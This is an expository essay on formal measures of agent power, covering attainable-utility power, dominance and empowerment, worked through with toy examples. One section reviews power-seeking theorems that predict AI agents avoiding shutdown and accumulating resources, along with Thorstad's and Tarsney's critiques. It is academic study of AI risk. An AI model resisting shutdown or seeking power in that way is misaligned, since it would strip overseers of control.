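# How formal measures of an agent's power choose the goals, environments and opponents they average over

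## What it means to measure power across counterfactual cases

A formal measure of power assigns a number to an agent's situation, with higher numbers when the agent could bring about more from there. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Political theorists have long argued over the concept of power, and since the 2000s artificial intelligence researchers have defined measures of it precise enough to compute. Two of the best known are empowerment, which measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later, and attainable-utility power, which averages how well the agent could do across many possible goals.

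*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, the political philosopher Pablo Gilabert holds that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. Both definitions concern what an agent *can* do, including things it never does. Anyone designing a measure of power therefore has to choose which unrealised cases to consider, and that choice can determine the agent's score before anyone has examined the agent.

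### Two rooms

In *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a locked room in his sleep and wakes to find someone he has longed to talk to. The man is glad to stay. Locke thought that he stayed voluntarily but was not at liberty, because he could not leave if he changed his mind.

Ann spends an evening in a locked room with good company. Ben spends his in an identical room next door, with equally good company but an unlocked door. Both talk happily all evening and neither touches the handle, so films of their evenings would match. Ben still has a power that Ann lacks, because he could have left.

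The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* breaks Locke's notion of freedom into two conditionals: if the agent wills to do something, she has the power to do it, and if she wills not to, she has the power to refrain. Ben satisfies both, but Ann satisfies only the one about staying. Commentators still dispute whether the wish of Locke's man causes him to stay, given that the door would have kept him there anyway. Measuring Ann's power doesn't require settling that dispute, because it depends on what would have happened if she had wished to leave.

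An agent can have power in this sense without exercising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares abilities with dispositions such as fragility. A person can raise her arm even while it hangs at her side, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever breaks it.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard formal model for the rooms is a Markov decision process, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present situation and the action taken. A *state* is a complete description of the situation, here either inside or outside. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as waiting or trying the door. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. If they try their doors, Ben is outside at the next step with probability 1, and Ann is still inside with probability 1.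 For simplicity, anyone who gets out stays out.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A *reward function* represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. The goal of staying gives 1 for every step inside and 0 for every step outside, and the goal of leaving gives the reverse. The *discount rate* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The *optimal value* of a state is the highest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy can obtain from it:

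$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ runs over policies, $R$ is the reward function and $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, starting from $s_0 = s$.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$. With the goal of staying, Ann and Ben each collect 1 at every step, for a discounted sum of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. With the goal of leaving, Ben collects 0 at step 0 and 1 at every later step, for a discounted sum of 9, while Ann gets 0. The rooms therefore differ only under the goal of leaving, which neither Ann nor Ben has.

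A power measure can also depend on whether the model puts the lock in the environment or in the state. In the version above, Ann and Ben face different transition functions, so they are in two different environments. The same situation could be modelled as a single environment with more states, such as "inside, door locked" and "inside, door unlocked". The same things happen to Ann and Ben in both models. But a measure that averages over environments may average out the lock's effect in the first model, while in the second it would still treat the lock as a feature of Ann's state.

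### The counterfactual range

The *counterfactual range* of a measure is the set of alternative cases used to evaluate an agent, along with the weight given to each case and whatever stays fixed across them. The cases may differ in the agent's goal, the environment, the behaviour of other agents, or the agent's own conduct.

In the example of the rooms, Ann's and Ben's power depends on how the goals are weighted. If all the weight falls on staying, both score 10. If staying and leaving get equal weight, Ben averages 9.5 and Ann 5. Turner and colleagues express such weights as a probability distribution over reward functions. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead use a list of goals, each defined as the set of states that count as attaining it, and require every state to belong to at least one goal. They want a wide list partly because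 they doubt that an observer can identify what people actually want, or that those wants stay the same. But a list that contains both "be outside" and "be outside or in the doorway" counts leaving twice. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) includes a rule that prevents this by requiring every possible course of events to fulfil exactly one goal.

The environment may vary too. A stock example in philosophy is a trained tennis player who is miles from any court. She has the *general* ability to serve but lacks the *specific* ability, because nothing she can do right now would be a serve. Her general ability may also be narrow, if she can serve only on a well-kept court with no wind. Similarly, Ann can leave most rooms on most evenings, but this counts toward her score only if the range of cases includes other rooms. Most of the formal measures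 score a state, which includes everything around the agent, so Ann may score lower than Ben even if she is just as strong and clever.

Other people's behaviour can often be modelled as part of the environment. Suppose a porter stands outside Ann's locked door and opens it whenever she tries the handle. Her transition function is now the same as Ben's, and her value for leaving rises to 9. If the porter instead has an independent 50% chance of opening the door at each try, Ann can keep trying, and her value is about 8.2. If half of all porters always open and the other half never do, and Ann does not know which kind she has, her value is 4.5. Her first try has a 50% chance of success in both of these cases, so a modeller also has to specify whether one refusal predicts another.

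A measure of power also depends on how we assume the agent will act. Optimal value is the value of the best possible policy, which may rely on facts about the transition function that the agent does not know. If a keypad replaces the porter and opens the door for only one four-digit code, some policy enters that code at once, so Ann's optimal value for leaving is 9. If she guesses at random at every step, her value is about 0.009. Turner and colleagues assume optimal play in their main results and relax the assumption in an appendix. Heitzig and Potham model how a person with a given goal would behave, including their mistakes.

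A version of this problem arises for the philosophical proposal that having an ability means that one would succeed if one tried. Keith Lehrer's counterexample, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a man with a pathological aversion to red sugar balls. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, so the proposal counts him as able to, but he cannot bring himself to choose. Measures that assign the agent a goal and then let it act on that goal leave out the step at which this man fails. A realistic model of conduct could include that step if the modeller thought to add it. The proposal also fails in the other direction, by denying abilities that people seem to have. A good golfer who misses an easy putt tried and failed, yet most people would say that she is able to make such putts.

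The golfer example suggests counting over many cases, which requires a fifth choice, the *aggregation rule*, to turn the results into one score. On a simplified version of Romy Jaster's account of ability, which the same encyclopedia entry describes, an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. The "relevant situations" are the counterfactual range, and "sufficiently high proportion" is the aggregation rule. In the rooms example, Ben scores 9.5 and Ann scores 5 if we take the mean, while Ben scores 9 and Ann scores 0 if we take the minimum.

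The rule also determines how the measure responds to a wider range of goals. If we add a third goal that neither can attain, such as being on the Moon, Ben's mean falls from 9.5 to about 6.3 though nothing about his room has changed, while the sum of his results stays at 19. A plain mean therefore violates Heitzig and Potham's axiom that adding an unreachable goal must not change a person's power.

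### Robust capacity

A *robust capacity* is an ability that persists across many of the cases in a counterfactual range. A claim of robustness needs to specify the kind of change involved, since an ability can survive some kinds and not others. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, distinguishes *local control*, which is success in all the cases very close to the actual one, from *global availability*, which is having the option in a wide variety of circumstances. A learner driver may have full local control over parking in the street where she practises but be unable to park anywhere else. Rolling less than a six with a fair die is an option for nearly everyone nearly everywhere, with a five in six chance of success, but nobody has local control over it.

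Kikkert requires success in *all* the nearest cases, not just most, because small risks of failure add up. A translator with a 99% chance of getting each sentence right, independently of the others, can reliably translate any one sentence. But her chance of translating a 200-sentence text without error is about 13%, so she would succeed only by luck.

Which cases count as close is a further choice, and in an example Kikkert discusses, it determines whether a success looks like skill. Artemis shoots at a practice target and hits it, unaware that Apollo has bewitched all the other targets so that no arrow can hit them. Her hit looks like a fluke if the close cases are shots at the bewitched targets, but like skill if they are shots at ordinary ones. Kikkert replies that Artemis exercised the ability to hit targets but not the ability to hit targets in bewitched surroundings. This seems right,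 and it means that the question "how able is she?" is not definite until we specify the range of cases.

One agent can just as easily be more robust than another across goals but less robust across environments. For example, two people might live in the same city in a region of 20 cities. The flyer depends on a single airline that serves all 20, while the driver has a car and can reach 12, including their home city. Each person's score is the share of cities they can reach, with every city counted as one possible goal, and there is a 10% chance that the airline stops flying.

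| | Airline flying | Airline grounded | Mean (90/10) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyer | 100% | 5% | 90.5% | 5% |
| Driver | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

While the airline operates, the flyer can satisfy any travel goal, so she would score 100% even with a thousand cities on the network. A grounding would remove all her options at once, but this weakness affects her score only if the range of cases includes a grounding. The result then also depends on the aggregation rule. The flyer has the higher mean until the chance of a grounding passes about 42%, whereas the driver has the higher minimum whenever the range includes a grounding.

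### Two tests

Whatever range and rule a measure uses, there are two kinds of case that may trip it up.

One is good fortune. Ann's mean of 5 comes entirely from the goal of staying, which she would achieve even if she slept through the evening. The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished luck, the probability of getting what one wants without trying, from decisiveness, the amount by which trying increases that probability. When her goal is to stay, Ann has plenty of luck and no decisiveness. The test is whether an outcome that happens whatever the agent does raises the agent's score.

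The other is *compliance*, which means other agents doing what the agent asks, orders or advises. Ann, who has an obliging porter, has the same optimal values as Ben, who has an unlocked door, but the porter might one day refuse. Her way out may still count as part of her power. Gilabert counts persuading and forcing people as ways of exercising power, and a general would have little power if she could bring about only what she could do with her own hands. One can test a measure by comparing two agents who can attain the same things, one of them only with other people's cooperation, and checking whether the measure gives appropriate credit for that cooperation and whether the score changes when the others might refuse.

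## Averaging over goals: attainable-utility power

Ann's and Ben's averages of 5 and 9.5 came from choosing some goals, working out how well the agent could do at each one, and taking the mean. Turner and colleagues based their measure, attainable-utility power (written POWER), on this method. The *attainable utility* of a goal is its optimal value.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) also uses attainable utility to make AI agents more careful. Its method rewards an agent for doing its task and penalises it for changing how well it could do at a set of other tasks. In small grid worlds, this produced cautious but effective behaviour even when the other tasks were random. This is some evidence that an average over arbitrary goals can reflect something real about an agent's situation.

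### The definition

For a state $s$, a discount rate $\gamma$ and a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions, attainable-utility power is

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

For each reward function $R$ in $\mathcal{D}$, the measure takes the optimal value of $s$ under $R$ and subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being in $s$ at the start. It then averages these differences, weighting each by the probability of its reward function, and multiplies the average by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$.

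Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$ because the agent doesn't control where it starts. Suppose a tenant is spending her last night in a flat that gives her a reward of 1. Tomorrow she must move permanently to a flat that gives her a reward of 0. Her optimal value is 1, but all of it comes from tonight, which her choices can't affect. Subtracting tonight's reward leaves her with 0.

The factor $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ corrects for the growth of discounted sums, which increase without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A reward of 1/2 at every step adds up to 5 when $\gamma = 0.9$, 50 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 500 when $\gamma = 0.999$, although the agent can do the same things in all three cases. The weights on the future steps, $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots$, add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by the inverse turns the sum of future rewards into a weighted average. If every reward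 lies between 0 and 1, so does the agent's power.

With equal weight on the goals of staying and leaving, Ben now scores 1 and Ann scores 0.5. Ben's earlier average was below 10 only because he spent step 0 on the wrong side of the door when his goal was to leave. Ann's 0.5 is still entirely luck in Barry's sense.

The formula finds the best policy for each goal before averaging, so the agent knows its goal before it acts. If Ben had to commit to one policy before learning whether he wanted to stay or leave, every policy would give him an expected score of 0.5, the same as Ann's. His advantage over her comes entirely from being able to act differently for different goals.

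### Three starting points

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with a small environment in which each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. To compare three of its states, it helps to picture them as rooms.

The *dead end* is a sealed room that the agent can never leave. In the *balcony room*, the agent can stay inside or go out onto a balcony, but it must come back in after one time step there. The *open rooms* are two rooms joined by an open door, and at every time step the agent can stay put or move to the other room.

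In the dead end, the agent gets the same reward at every future step, whatever it does. That reward is a single draw between 0 and 1, so it averages 1/2.

In the open rooms, the agent goes to whichever room has the higher reward and stays there. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the score is 2/3.

From the balcony room, the agent can pick the better of room and balcony at step 1, for an average of 2/3. At step 2 it is always inside, either because it prefers the room or because it has to come back, and the room's reward averages 1/2. The pattern then repeats. Each even-numbered step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the odd-numbered step before it, so the score is

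$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

| Starting state | $\gamma = 0.1$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Balcony room | 0.652 | 0.611 | 0.588 |
| Open rooms | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A very impatient agent cares almost only about step 1, when the balcony is as good as a second room. A patient agent also cares about later steps, and going onto the balcony means having to come back in. The score for the balcony room therefore falls from nearly 2/3 towards 7/12 (about 0.583) as $\gamma$ rises towards 1.

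With $\gamma = 0.5$, one possible draw gives the starting room a reward of 0.3 in all three cases, and the balcony and the second open room 0.9 each. The dead end then contributes 0.3 to its average, the balcony room 0.7 and the open rooms 0.9. If the starting room had the 0.9 and the alternative the 0.3, all three would contribute 0.9, because the agent would stay where it was. The differences in the table come entirely from the draws in which the agent would rather be somewhere else.

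### What stays the same for every goal

The counterfactuals vary the agent's goal and hold nearly everything else fixed. They share one transition function, so the world responds to what the agent does, not to what it wants. Suppose Ann's porter can tell why she wants to leave, and would let her out to see a doctor but not to go to a party. The model cannot represent this difference unless the modeller writes it into the states or the actions.

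The measure also assumes that the agent acts optimally for every goal, as if it always knew the right keypad code. Turner and colleagues point out that, by this measure, an ordinary person who buys a lottery ticket therefore has the power to win.

Because rewards depend only on the state, the range of goals excludes those about how the agent reaches a state, such as arriving without having broken a promise, unless the state's description records that history.

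The discount rate is also the same for every goal, and it limits how much a reversible step can change the agent's power. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, then its power in those two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A single step can therefore change a patient agent's power much only if the agent can't quickly undo it, as when it walks into the dead end.

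### The goals and the states decide the ranking

The ranking of the three rooms depends on the choice of uniform, independent rewards, as Turner and colleagues say. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only the reward function that gives 1 to the dead end and 0 to everything else, the dead end gets the maximum score of 1. The open rooms get 0, because an agent in them cannot reach the dead end.

A less extreme distribution can also reverse the ranking. Suppose that with probability $p$ the agent's goal is to be in the dead end, and otherwise its rewards are uniform and independent as before. The dead end then scores $p + (1-p)/2$ and the open rooms score $2(1-p)/3$. Both score 4/7 at $p = 1/7$. If $p$ is any higher than this, about 14%, the dead end gives the agent more power than the open rooms.

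The modeller's description of the states can change the ranking just as easily. In the example, "in the sealed room" is one state. Suppose a modeller divides it into $n$ spots, lets the agent move between any two in one step, and gives each spot its own independent reward. The agent goes to the best spot and stays there. The largest of $n$ uniform draws averages $n/(n+1)$, so the score rises from 1/2 to 2/3 with two spots, 0.9 with nine and 0.99 with 99. With nine spots, the prisoner is rated as having more power than someone with two open rooms, even though the prisoner still can't leave.

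The score rises because the agent can choose between the spots. If it moved among them at random, its average reward would still be 1/2.

One remedy is to describe everything in equal detail. If the modeller also divides each open room into nine spots, the open rooms score 18/19, or about 0.947, and move back ahead of the cell's 0.9. But their lead shrinks from 0.167 to 0.047, and real situations have no obvious unit of equal detail. Another remedy is to give all nine spots in the cell the same reward in every draw, which keeps the cell's score at 1/2. This assumes that no goal worth including depends on where in the cell the prisoner stands. The assumption is reasonable for most prisoners, but it is a judgement about what matters to agents, and the modeller has to make it because it isn't part of the formula.

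### Comparisons that hold for most permutations

Turner and colleagues respond to the first problem, the dependence on $\mathcal{D}$, by asking which comparisons hold up when the rewards are shuffled among the states. For example, one goal favours the dead end, giving it a reward of 1 and each of the two open rooms 0. Moving the 1 to either open room gives the open rooms more power than the dead end, so they have more power under two of the three arrangements.

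In general, the *orbit* of a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ with bounded rewards is the collection of all distributions that result from reassigning the rewards among the states. State $s$ has at least as much power as state $s'$ for "most" distributions if, in *every* orbit, at least as many members give $s$ strictly more power as give it strictly less. This is weaker than the usual sense of "most" because members that give the two states equal power don't count, and an even split is enough.

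Their theorem gives a symmetry condition under which this holds. A policy's *visit distribution* lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state. The theorem ignores visit distributions from $s'$ that are never the single best one under any reward function and discount rate. The condition is met if some way of swapping state labels in pairs turns every remaining visit distribution from $s'$ into one available from $s$. Turner and colleagues then say that $s$ contains a copy of the options at $s'$.

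The balcony room and the open rooms meet this condition. We can see this by swapping the balcony room with the first open room, where the agent starts, and the balcony with the second open room. "Stay inside forever" then becomes "stay in the first room forever", and "go back and forth to the balcony" becomes "go back and forth between the rooms". The agent in the open rooms can do both, and it can also move to the second room and stay there, which has no counterpart on the balcony.

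The proof applies the same reward swap to every distribution under which the balcony room has more power. After the swap, the open rooms have more power. Different distributions stay different after the swap, so at least as many distributions favor the open rooms as favor the balcony room. The reverse claim fails because the open rooms also have an extra option that is sometimes the single best one.

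This explains the result in the uniform example. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the rewards among states leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The ranking must therefore hold for that member, whether or not the rewards are uniformly distributed.

The theorem compares states two at a time, so the distributions under which the dead end ranks below the balcony room may not be the ones under which the balcony room ranks below the open rooms. Also, the state with more power isn't always the better choice. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path leads to a junction with a power of 3/4, because three final destinations lie beyond it, and the other leads to a junction with a power of 2/3, because only two of those three do. The more powerful junction is the better choice for only a third of the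 uniformly drawn reward functions. For the other two-thirds, the best destination can be reached from both junctions, and the less powerful one is the better route to it.

The permutation argument removes the need to choose weights for the states, but the modeller still has to choose the states, and the result depends on that choice. If the modeller divides a prison cell into nine spots but leaves two open rooms undivided, the cell contains a copy of the options in the rooms, because the two rooms can be swapped with two of the spots. By the theorem, the prisoner then has at least as much power as someone who can choose between the two rooms, for most reward distributions.

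### From most goals to actual agents

Turner and colleagues wanted the theorem for a purpose beyond measurement. They argue that shutdown is a dead end for an AI agent, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, and they conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines whether this supports the fear that AI agents would permanently disempower humanity. His earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raised five challenges to such theorems, and the 2026 paper presses three. The argument he criticises runs roughly as follows:

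1. States with more options give an agent more power, for most permutations of its goals.
2. Actions that keep more options open are optimal, for most permutations of its goals.
3. Shutdown leaves no options, so actual AI agents will probably avoid it.
4. Agents of this kind will pursue power so far that, if they succeed, humans lose control for good.

Thorstad does not dispute the mathematics behind the claims about permutations. His objections concern the steps to actual agents and to catastrophe.

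Thorstad objects that the argument needs to show why an agent would set out to disempower humans, whereas resistance to shutdown would explain only why humans couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to. He adds that power in Turner and colleagues' sense is only a good position for achieving one's goals, so an agent could want it in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

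This objection succeeds against the full argument, and Turner and colleagues don't really claim otherwise. They present the step to resources as a conjecture and say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The objection does not count against the measure, because a capacity to do many things is worth measuring even if the agent only ever uses it for one purpose, such as saving whales.

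Thorstad's next objection turns the division of states into a practical proposal, which is to replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Within Dreamland, the agent can get from any state to any other in one step. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of the options everywhere else, so by the same theorem, entering it is optimal for most permutations of the agent's goals. Each state in Dreamland would stand for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

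Thorstad sees two ways to respond. One is to accept that most agents would go into Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to keep agents out of trouble. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them alike. He sympathizes with the second response but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If a thousand similar states count as one, the fact that shutdown is one state doesn't show that agents will avoid it.

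The best reply is probably to accept the second response and count something other than states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) do this in an example from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that uses the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The reward depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds, and they shuffle the values of these four items. Two screens that show the same items always have the same value, so adding a thousand such screens changes nothing. If "counting sheep" is likewise one feature, Dreamland is one option however many states it contains. This answers the objection but requires a list of features that agents might care about, which is an example of the substantive assumptions about agents that Thorstad says arguments for power-seeking need.

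The last objection is that a result about most permutations of an agent's values doesn't show what the agent will do, because it acts on its actual values. Thorstad imagines an agent choosing between the left room, the right room and shutdown in Turner and colleagues' environment. It values shutdown at 3, each of the left room's two states at 2, each of the right room's states at 1, and the states on the way at 0. It will choose shutdown. Swapping the 3 with another value can produce an agent that prefers one of the rooms, but this has no effect on what the original agent does.

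Thorstad uses his own values to answer the objection that the agent is lucky because its values could easily have been different. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four acts, and a crime comes out best in 18 of them. Nobody would conclude that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. His upbringing and capacity for moral learning made some assignments far more likely than others, and he thinks the same could be true of an AI agent that learns values reasonably well.

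Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, acknowledging that their "most" gives every member of an orbit the same weight, though some are more likely than others to come up in practice, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and Tadepalli go further by permuting the settings of the process that produces the agent rather than the agent's values.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" considers any procedure that takes in a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, $A$, to another, $B$, if some permutation turns every parameter that makes $A$ more likely into one that makes $B$ more likely. If $n$ such permutations exist, and they all produce different parameters, then each orbit (the set of all permuted versions of a parameter) contains at least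 $n$ times as many parameters that favour $B$ as favour $A$. The paper's simplest example is a game of Pac-Man that can end in death, a cherry or an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six orders, and a fruit does in the other four.

The theorem covers even agents that choose badly or learn by trial and error, as long as changing the parameter can redirect them. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room, so no assignment of values to the items will produce an agent that does. A better algorithm can explore the next three rooms and find a sword. If the key in the first room is worth more than the sword, the trained agent stays, and swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, because much of a method's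 usefulness comes from being able to redirect agents to new tasks.

This gives a clearer meaning to the claim that an agent's values "could easily have been different", since engineers can change a reward setting. But the theorem still counts settings equally, and designers don't choose them at random, so the count doesn't show how likely any given setting is to be chosen. Turner and Tadepalli also accept that a reward function may not describe the goals that a trained agent ends up with. So Thorstad's objection still holds against any *prediction* that rests on the count alone.

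This objection has much less force against the measure, because measuring someone's power doesn't require the counterfactual goals to be probable. Thorstad has the power to rob the old lady, and Ben has the power to leave a room he would never want to leave. The goals used to measure capacity can therefore sensibly include ones the agent will never have. But then the weights in $\mathcal{D}$ can't simply be the probabilities that the agent has each goal, and someone has to say what they represent instead.

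### Easy and hard to please

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the claim that power is useful for most goals. He thinks there is some truth in it and tries to state it with fewer assumptions. He objects that the earlier theorems assume that an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards over time, and that they assume a good deal about the situations it faces. Turner and Tadepalli partly answer the first objection by covering any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

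Tarsney's own model is a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. Each policy produces a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome, and having power means having a wide range of lotteries to choose from. He defines a "random agent", whose utilities for the outcomes come from an unknown distribution. He assumes that this distribution is symmetric across outcomes, rules out no region of possible utilities and gives zero probability to indifference among all outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility and picks at random among equally good options.

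In this model, a random agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers all the same lotteries as the alternative and some others besides. The result is weaker if one position contains only a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, as in the permutation theorem. Tarsney gives this example, with three outcomes:

- Going up leads to a single lottery, with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for the three outcomes.
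- Going down leads to a choice between two lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

Swapping the first two outcomes turns the single lottery from going up into one of the two from going down, so going down offers strictly more. Yet an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will go up, and one with the opposite preference will go down, so an agent with randomly drawn utilities is equally likely to do either. Averaged over uniform, independent utilities, attainable utility is still higher for going down, at about 0.528 compared with 0.5, because the agents that prefer going down gain more from the extra choice. As at Turner and colleagues' fork, an option's average attainable utility and its chance of being chosen are different quantities.

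Tarsney's main negative result is that no complete ranking of positions can predict what random agents tend to choose. With three outcomes, his proof compares two positions. With a *veto*, the agent rules out one outcome and gets a 1/2 chance of each of the others. With a *boost*, it picks one outcome to have a 3/5 chance, and the others have a 1/5 chance each.

If an agent is easy to please, with two outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, the veto guarantees it a value of 1 and the boost gives it 4/5. If it is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and two worth 0, the veto gives it 1/2 and the boost 3/5. In general, the veto is better exactly when the middle outcome's value is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best.

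Permuting the utilities doesn't settle which position gives more power, because it changes which outcomes are good but not how many are. Every permutation of the easy-to-please agent's utilities favours the veto, and every permutation of the hard-to-please agent's favours the boost. Averaging over uniform, independent utilities gives the veto a score of 0.625 and the boost 0.6, but this ranking depends on an assumption about how common middling outcomes are, and nothing about the two positions justifies that assumption.

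Tarsney partly answers the sceptics with an argument that also limits his own negative result. *Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility. Since expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The gaps in the ranking therefore matter less for agents with a good chance of controlling almost everything than they do in today's world, where even the most powerful people can't hope for near-absolute power and seeking power means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

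### Ranking without weights

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calls the distribution over rewards the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems and starts from an ordering of states that doesn't require such a distribution. One state *dominates* another if its optimal value is at least as high for every reward function. Equivalently, the agent can bring about from the first state every pattern of future visits that it could bring about from the second.

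Attainable-utility power is one of many ways to turn the set of available futures into a number. If adding futures never lowers such a measure, it will never score a state above one that dominates it, though it may score the two equally.

The comparison has to leave out the reward for the starting state, or no state will ever dominate a different one. For any two states $x$ and $y$, some reward function gives −1 to $x$ and 0 to everything else. An agent that starts in $x$ receives the penalty immediately, while an agent that starts in $y$ receives it later, at a discount, or not at all. The second agent does better, so $x$ does not dominate $y$. Without the starting reward, some states do dominate others. For example, a traveller at a junction with roads to Paris, Lyon and Nice dominates one at a junction with roads only to Paris and Lyon, if each road takes one step and both travellers stay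 where they arrive.

The order needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked. The open rooms don't dominate the dead end, because an agent whose goal is to be in the dead end is better off there. In Oberman's more lifelike example, one person is wealthy but housebound and another is poor but mobile. Each can do things the other can't, so neither dominates.

The comparisons below use progressively stronger assumptions about goals: none at all, then equal treatment of every permutation, then uniform and independent rewards.

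| Comparison | Dominance | Most permutations | Uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three roads or two of the same roads | Three roads | Three roads | 0.750 to 0.667 |
| Open rooms or dead end | Unranked | Open rooms | 0.667 to 0.500 |
| Veto or boost | Unranked | Unranked | 0.625 to 0.600 |

Even Ann and Ben are only sometimes comparable. If the lock is part of the environment, they both start in the state "inside". Ben can do everything that Ann can and can also leave, so his position dominates hers. If the lock is part of the state, Ann does better than Ben under a reward function that gives 1 to being locked in and 0 to everything else. The dominance order doesn't weight goals, so it can't discount this one for being rare. When the lock is part of the state, Ben's position dominates Ann's only if he can also lock himself in.

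## Counting distinguishable outcomes: empowerment

Empowerment doesn't consider goals, so like dominance it needs no weights on them, but unlike dominance it gives every state a number. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, using the mathematics engineers use to calculate how much information a telephone line can carry. They treated the agent's actions as the message sent and its later sensor readings as the message received.

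### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose a lift has four buttons, one for each of four floors, and a rider presses each button equally often. Someone who hasn't seen which button she pressed is uncertain where the lift will stop. *Entropy* measures this uncertainty in bits:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

Four equally likely floors have an entropy of 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify the right one. *Mutual information* is the amount by which this uncertainty falls for someone who learns the action:

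$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

where $H(S \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. If the lift works, none remains, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If the buttons are disconnected and the lift stops at random, the full 2 bits remain and the mutual information is 0. The lift still visits all four floors, but the rider has no say in which.

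A faulty lift falls in between. Suppose each button leads with equal probability to its own floor or the next one up, and the top button leads to the top or bottom floor. Knowing the button leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the floor, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The rider gets the same 1 bit using only buttons 1 and 3, because button 1 always leads to floor 1 or 2 and button 3 to floor 3 or 4. She can reach all four floors, but she can reliably choose only between the lower pair and the upper pair.

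Mutual information also depends on the rider's habits. If she always presses button 2 in a working lift, nobody is ever uncertain where it will stop, and the mutual information is 0. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any distribution over actions can produce:

$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

The working lift has a capacity of 2 bits, the faulty one 1 bit and the disconnected one 0, whoever rides in them.

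### From capacity to empowerment

Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write the version for a particular state $s$ and a horizon of $n$ steps in essentially this form:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, O_n \mid s)$$

where $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the agent's next $n$ actions and $O_n$ is its sensor reading after the last of them. If nothing happens by chance, this reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. Four outcomes that it can select give 2 bits, and actions without effect give $\log_2 1 = 0$.

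Ben, who can wait or open his unlocked door, has a one-step empowerment of 1 bit. Ann has 0, because she will stay inside no matter what she does. Her attainable-utility power of 0.5 came from the goal of staying, but an outcome she can't avoid adds nothing to her empowerment. If a porter opens her door with probability 1/2 each time she tries it, her one-step empowerment is about 0.32 bits. Her ten-step empowerment is about 0.99 bits, because ten tries almost always get her out.

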